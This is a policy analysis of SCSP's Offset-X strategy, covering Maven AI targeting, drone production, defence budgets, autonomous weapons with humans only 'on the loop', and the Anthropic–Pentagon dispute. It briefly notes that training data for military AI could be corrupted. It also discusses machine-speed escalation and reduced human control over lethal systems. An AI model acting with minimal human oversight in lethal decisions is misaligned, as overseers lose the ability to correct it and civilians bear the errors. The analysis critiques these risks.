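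According to Probasco, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The result is remarkable, but it concerns only the efficiency of targeting, not whether the smaller cell chose better targets or harmed fewer civilians. Probasco's team based the study on interviews, public records and a visit to one development exercise, and did not publish the method behind the comparison or any error rates. Exercises also do not reproduce an enemy who is jamming the data and firing back.

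The headcount also leaves out much of the work behind the system. At least 21 companies contributed to Maven, some of them at a loss. Soldiers still had to watch the algorithms closely and switched some off when accuracy dropped.

SCSP later made the result sound more general than it was. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) says the corps could find and engage targets with about 1% of "the usual number of personnel". The comparison was with one wartime cell rather than average practice, and Probasco describes that cell as widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

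Even so, Maven achieved part of what CJADC2 promised because one corps could experiment without waiting for a Pentagon-wide plan. The drawback was that the corps's version still lacked secure long-term funding in 2024. The Pentagon decided to make Maven a formal programme in 2026, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

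### Software purchasing and the 2025 target

Since 2020 the Pentagon has had a faster route for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, which lets a programme release small, frequent updates instead of fixing every requirement at the start. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally endorsed it in March 2025. Only 82 programmes had adopted it by then, according to SCSP, which cited the Pentagon's acquisition university.

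That number counts the programmes that changed their procedures and does not measure how much sooner soldiers received working software. SCSP itself worried that some programmes would relabel their old practices to fit the new rules. It also complained that security approval was still slow. In 2023 it had proposed letting agencies accept each other's approvals and using lighter checks for less sensitive software.

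The US military mostly missed SCSP's 2025 target for human-machine teaming, which SCSP had set in 2022 for the first teaming capabilities and in 2023 for decision aids. Some units had useful decision aids by then, such as Maven, but SCSP found in September 2025 that most US forces had yet to adopt such tools. Combat units that mix people and autonomous machines were still mainly plans, which the services expected to carry out within ten years. The Army was aiming for its first such formations in 2027, and the Navy wanted to work this way by 2030.

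### How SCSP marked its own work

Lyons and colleagues acknowledged the lack of progress, calling the move to dispersed forces "far too slow and uneven" and citing GAO's findings on CJADC2. But they also saw real changes in the services, including more than $500 million in one Air Force budget for operating from scattered bases. Several of these changes began before Offset-X. In 2018, for example, the Army published its concept for fighting in all domains.

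Their assessment is weaker in two places. The review covers dispersed operations, human-machine teaming and software but omits Replicator, which tested all three to some extent and had just missed its deadline. Schmidt and Bajraktari also declared in the foreword that events had "validated" the importance of Offset-X's main ideas. GAO and the Replicator reports support SCSP's complaint that the Pentagon moves slowly, but they cannot show whether moving faster would deter China.

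### The argument over Ukraine

SCSP's main evidence that its ideas work in battle comes from Ukraine. Lyons and colleagues wrote that by 2025 both sides were using millions of drones a year. Drones and other sensors could find a moving vehicle or a soldier's phone call within minutes, which made it very hard to gather a large force unseen. Ukrainian software combined the sensor reports into a shared map. Both armies had begun using AI to guide drones through the last part of their flight, when jamming often cuts the link to the operator.

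That last change responds to heavy drone losses. SCSP's 2023 report cited a study of the war's first months that found about 90% of the drones were lost, mostly to electronic countermeasures. The average quadcopter survived three flights.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, sees more continuity. *Back in the Trenches*, his 2023 essay for Foreign Affairs, argued that new weapons had changed the war gradually rather than revolutionised it. On this view, armies have survived increasingly lethal weapons since the First World War by spreading out, digging in and combining infantry, armour and artillery, and how well they do this still matters more than which weapons they own. SCSP does not reject all of this, and its 2023 report cited Biddle's earlier work on the value of combined arms.

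When Ukraine tried to break through Russian lines with massed armour, it ran into deep minefields, tank traps and trenches. SCSP stresses that Russian forces detected the attackers and concentrated fire on them. Biddle's argument gives more weight to the depth of the defences, which would have stopped many attacks in earlier wars too. The Russians had both advantages, so it is impossible to tell from this failure alone which mattered more.

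Biddle's essay also predates the present scale of drone use, so it cannot show what effect drones have had since. SCSP's figures are newer, but the number of drones in use is a poor measure of their effect on the outcome. SCSP itself describes a war in which attackers struggle to advance and industrial output matters enormously, as was also the case in 1917.

Distance makes the lessons harder to apply to the Pacific. Small quadcopters work well when the enemy is a few kilometres away. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and the US base on Guam is more than 2,500 km from Taiwan. Drones that can cover such distances need more fuel and larger airframes, which makes them more expensive to lose. SCSP conceded that other theatres would "differ in some of the details", but this understates the problem.

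Its better evidence comes from naval warfare. Ukraine used sea drones to weaken Russia's position in the Black Sea, and in October 2023 the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, fired cruise missiles and drones at the destroyer USS Carney, which had to use costly interceptors. In both cases the weaker side operated near its own coast against larger ships. That is encouraging for Taiwan, whose defenders would attack an invasion fleet close to shore. But China could use the same methods from its own coast against American ships coming to help.

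## September 2025 to December 2026: the revised strategy and its critics

SCSP published *Offset-X Evolved* on 18 September 2025. SCSP's 2022 strategy had aimed to restore American military-technological superiority, but Lyons and colleagues now ruled out the pursuit of "presently unrealistic supremacy". They argued that the United States could no longer defeat any combination of rivals at once, as it could after the Cold War. They also called overmatch, the strength to overpower any single rival, "unattainable", and argued that pulling back from commitments abroad would invite attacks on allies. That left an offset strategy, which they expected to cost less than matching China ship for ship.

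But two pages later, they presented their plan as a way to "maintain U.S. warfighting overmatch". Schmidt and Bajraktari's foreword suggests one way to reconcile the two statements by redefining overmatch as the speed at which a force adapts. By that definition, a smaller force could still be ahead. But SCSP offered no measure of that speed, so it is hard to know whether the United States has this advantage or whether Chinese leaders would believe it does.

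### Sensors, AI and autonomous weapons

In the new strategy, large numbers of sensors, from satellites to undersea microphones, collect information. AI combines their reports, ranks the threats and recommends a response, which autonomous weapons carry out in numbers that crewed forces could not match. At the launch, James Ryseff, one of the report's lead authors, compared the sensors, AI and weapons to "interconnected gears" (Waterman, 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach*). The sensors also record what happened so that engineers and factories can improve the next batch of weapons.

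In one of SCSP's examples, China fires missiles at an American carrier group and at an Army air-defence battery on allied soil. Today each unit might deal with its own threat. Under the new concept, software sends fighters after the launchers, assigns interceptors to the incoming missiles and passes Air Force radar data to the battery. Commanders approve or adjust the plan within moments.

This chain works only if all three links work. If, for illustration, each link worked 90% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real failures would often be connected, because software that receives false data may recommend the wrong target with high confidence.

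The PLA would probably attack the sensors first, and SCSP's answer was still to have plenty of backups. Extra sensors protect well against destruction but less well against deception, since a good decoy can fool every sensor of the same type. Chinese experts believe the US undersea surveillance system has several weaknesses, according to a US Naval War College professor cited by Peck (2025) in *China's military wants to target US undersea sensor network*.

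AI can fail even when the sensors work. A war produces situations missing from the training data, and China could corrupt that data, a tactic SCSP proposed in 2022 for use against Chinese military AI. A fault in shared software can mislead every unit that uses it, not just one headquarters as a mistaken analyst would.

Autonomous weapons can run out, lose contact or lack software that lets different models work together, the problem that had hampered Replicator.

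SCSP also changed its view of the human role. In 2022 human-machine teaming was a central aim, but Lyons and colleagues now called it a "stepping stone" towards "machine–machine teaming", in which groups of uncrewed systems work together with minimal direct human control. Underwater vehicles might hunt in packs, and robots on land might carry out ambushes largely by themselves. People would still set strategy and aims.

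Ylli Bajraktari described this to Manea as having humans "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it, while a person on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the machine can act without approval. SCSP did not say which decisions would need approval. In its missile example, ships launch interceptors automatically, yet commanders also approve the plan. Automatic fire is easier to justify against an incoming missile than in an ambush on land, where the machine may have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

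### The lost war of 2027

The report opens with an invented scenario in which the United States loses a war over Taiwan in 2027. SCSP labelled the scenario "strictly hypothetical", and it was not the result of a wargame.

In the story, thousands of cheap American drones disrupt the Chinese landing, but the US loses tens of thousands of drones within days. US factories are only starting to make replacements, while Chinese factories are already at full production. American units report software faults and wait weeks for repairs. Several Southeast Asian governments delay or refuse access to bases.

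The scenario shows SCSP's worries clearly, but it isn't evidence for the recommendations, because SCSP chose the causes of the defeat. It also portrays the Pentagon too favorably in one respect, since Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones by August 2025.

SCSP cited figures showing that start-ups received less than 1% of defence procurement and that over 80% of the Pentagon's drone money went to research and development. Replicator's first round spent about a fifth of its budget on an attack drone with a fifteen-year-old design.

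### Dynamic deterrence

SCSP's new proposal for preventing such a war was dynamic deterrence, which would keep large numbers of cheap autonomous systems continuously present near Chinese forces. Lyons and colleagues argued that the United States and China were already in "confrontation", a phase between ordinary competition and crisis in which a country uses coercion to improve its position. When Chinese ships harass a neighbour, the United States can usually send only a scarce, expensive ship for a short visit. Autonomous vessels and aircraft could stay much longer, and commanders could add more as a crisis grew.

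This could deter China by giving allies visible support against everyday coercion and by confronting an invasion force with weapons already in place. Daily operations would also show engineers what worked. SCSP wanted the United States to punish Chinese cyberattackers more aggressively.

Lyons and colleagues accepted that operating so close to Chinese forces would raise the risk of accidents and miscalculation, but wrote that "the benefits are worth the tradeoffs". They did not estimate the size of the benefits or the risks. The PLA could also learn from these operations by recording the drones' signals and practising against them before a war.

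Uncrewed systems might make incidents less dangerous, because a president has less reason to retaliate for a lost drone than for dead sailors. For the same reason, China might be more willing to shoot one down. Frequent small incidents could then become normal, and a serious attack would be harder to recognise.

### Replacing a thousand drones a day

SCSP wanted the Pentagon to adopt a "production mindset". The Pentagon would still stockpile critical weapons, but when buying drones and other evolving technology, it would prioritize cheap, fast manufacture over maximum performance or a long service life. An advanced drone bought today may be obsolete before a war starts, while a factory can switch to a newer design.

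The number of replacement drones a force needs depends on how many flights each drone survives. If 3,000 drones each fly once a day and survive three flights on average, as quadcopters did early in the war in Ukraine, keeping the force at full strength takes about 1,000 new drones a day, or 365,000 a year. It would take 300 a day if drones survived ten flights on average, and 3,000 a day if every drone blew up on its target.

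The Pentagon's first order of 30,000 small attack drones for 2026 would last a month at 1,000 a day, or ten days if each flew only once. Lyons and colleagues called China the leading producer and exporter of drones, but gave no output figure for China or the United States. They reported that Ukraine made nearly two million in 2024, about 5,500 a day, after making almost none before the war. A country can expand production quickly when it has to, but Ukraine did so over years of fighting.

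China's manufacturing lead is a serious objection to a strategy that depends on many cheap machines. The best reply is that the United States doesn't need to match China's total. Taiwan's defenders need enough weapons to stop an invasion fleet, and a factory that makes hobby quadcopters can't immediately produce aircraft able to cross the strait with a heavy load. But new drones built in Ohio are of little use if the PLA has closed the ports and runways near Taiwan, so drones stored or built in the region would matter more in the first weeks.

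### What SCSP's proposals would cost

To pay for the change, SCSP wanted each service to spend at least 20% of its procurement budget on evolving technologies. This would help companies through the "Valley of Death", where promising prototypes fail because nobody buys them in quantity. It would also encourage private investment, as government airmail contracts did for aviation in the 1920s.

The table gives an idea of the scale, using procurement figures for the 2027 spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The committee had approved the bill, but Congress had not enacted it.

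| | Procurement in the Senate bill | 20% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Army | $61.3 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Navy | $113.4 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Air Force | $78.9 billion | $15.8 billion |
| All procurement | $285.6 billion | $57.1 billion |

SCSP also proposed an innovation fund of at least 1% of the defence budget, which the defence secretary could spend without waiting for the annual budget process. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the bill's total at $1,072.7 billion, so the fund would be at least about $10.7 billion. The fund would speed up purchases but weaken Congress's control over what the Pentagon buys.

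The 20% rule has two weaknesses. The services could relabel existing programmes as "evolving", much as SCSP feared they would with software. The money would also have to come from other weapons. The Senate committee concluded from American operations in 2026 that munitions stocks were too small, and put $47.2 billion into additional munitions, compared with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences. But it agreed with SCSP that the Pentagon was slow to buy innovative technology and to learn from recent wars.

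Two new commands would carry out the reforms. A Joint Warfare and Innovation Command would decide how the services should fight together and help develop and buy the technology they need to do so. A US Digital Command would replace Cyber Command and also take charge of electronic warfare and influence operations. A new Digital Warfare Corps would supply the Digital Command's staff, roughly as the Space Force supplies people to Space Command.

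### What the Pentagon and Congress did in 2026

The closest match to SCSP's proposals was the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star officer would lead it and that it would have "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of autonomous systems. Hegseth wanted to join purchasing to operations so that soldiers and engineers could adapt equipment together. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would set up its own component.

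This command resembles SCSP's innovation command but has a narrower remit, and the resemblance does not prove that SCSP influenced it. The command needs legislation, and its target date is 1 October 2027, late in the year in which SCSP set its imagined war. None of the other measures Vincent reported from the speech created a digital command or a 1% fund.

The budget for autonomy was much less settled. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon asked in April for up to $54.6 billion in 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had absorbed Replicator. That was about 240 times the 2026 figure of $225.9 million, although some of the money was for existing activity. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, which put the request at $53.6 billion, that it combined all uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance.

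Most of the money depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures (Breaking Defense, 2026). On 23 November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress had run out of time to use it (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). The Senate committee's bill added $3 billion for the group through the ordinary budget, while the House Appropriations Committee provided $1 billion. Either amount would be a large increase on 2026 but only a small part of the request.

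The Senate committee had good reason to prefer ordinary funding, because companies are more likely to build factories if they expect orders every year. SCSP makes the same argument for the 20% rule. Money wasn't the only constraint, since nearly a year after Congress passed an earlier package of one-time funds, the government had committed only half of it.

### Escalation at machine speed

Few critics have addressed *Offset-X Evolved* by name, so most objections to it apply to AI-based warfare in general. One is that speed, which SCSP treats as an advantage, could turn an accident into a war. For example, American and Chinese drones might patrol the same water, each programmed to spread out and aim when the other side's drones come too close. If a fault made an American drone turn sharply, the Chinese drones would react, the American drones would react to them, and both sides would be preparing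 to fire before an officer had understood the first movement.

SCSP answers that people set the aims and supervise, but this works only if they have time to intervene. Commanders could require approval before the first shot in peacetime and allow faster responses once a war has begun. This would reduce the danger but give up some of the speed SCSP wants, and someone would have to decide when the war had begun.

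The problem grows if China builds similar systems. In early December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds said that China's integration of AI into its strike networks had moved much faster than expected over the past year (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). If Rounds is right, the United States may lose the lead in decision speed that the strategy relies on, and commanders on both sides would have little time to think.

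Speed can also create pressure to strike first. Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote that a battlefield where everyone can see everything favours the defender, yet "raises the risk of preemption". A side that can see its enemy's missiles and fears losing its own has a reason to fire early. SCSP again proposes dispersal, which should make waiting safer.

That remedy is weaker if attackers regain the advantage. Jensen's *The Art of Swarming* (2026) argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive when commanders have a clear plan for using them. This supports SCSP's case for swarms as weapons but makes them a riskier basis for deterrence, because a swarm that can stop an invasion might also look to China like preparation for a surprise attack.

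### Maven in the Iran war

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was a much harsher test of AI targeting than the Army's exercises. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams were working at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each decision.

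One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so Maven's part in the strike remains unknown.

Even so, the case shows the limits of keeping a human in charge. If the intelligence is old, faster software can lead a commander to the wrong answer sooner. A person who approves hundreds of recommendations may also stop checking them properly. Lyons and colleagues wanted training to build confidence in AI systems while teaching people how to supervise them. Such training would need to include wrong recommendations so that officers learn when to refuse one. On the other hand, software could have caught an outdated record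 that tired analysts missed, if someone had designed it to check.

### Depending on commercial AI

During the war, Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

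In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a supply chain risk designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and it still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

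The dispute matters for Offset-X because SCSP calls the commercial technology industry America's new "strategic depth" and advises the military to build fewer of its own systems. A supplier may object to the uses SCSP has in mind, such as machines that fight with little human control. The government may also cut itself off from a leading model, as it risked doing here. Contracts with several companies would help, but changing models takes time because soldiers must test the new one and learn where it fails.

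The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, which creates a further difficulty for SCSP's strategy. SCSP wants software to be updated constantly, sometimes overnight, and a company that supplies those updates has some influence over how the system behaves. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by running models on its own computers and testing each update before using it, but the tests would delay the updates.

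Copying also remains a problem. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that military secrecy does little to prevent it, because rivals need only study the public models on which the Pentagon's AI relies.
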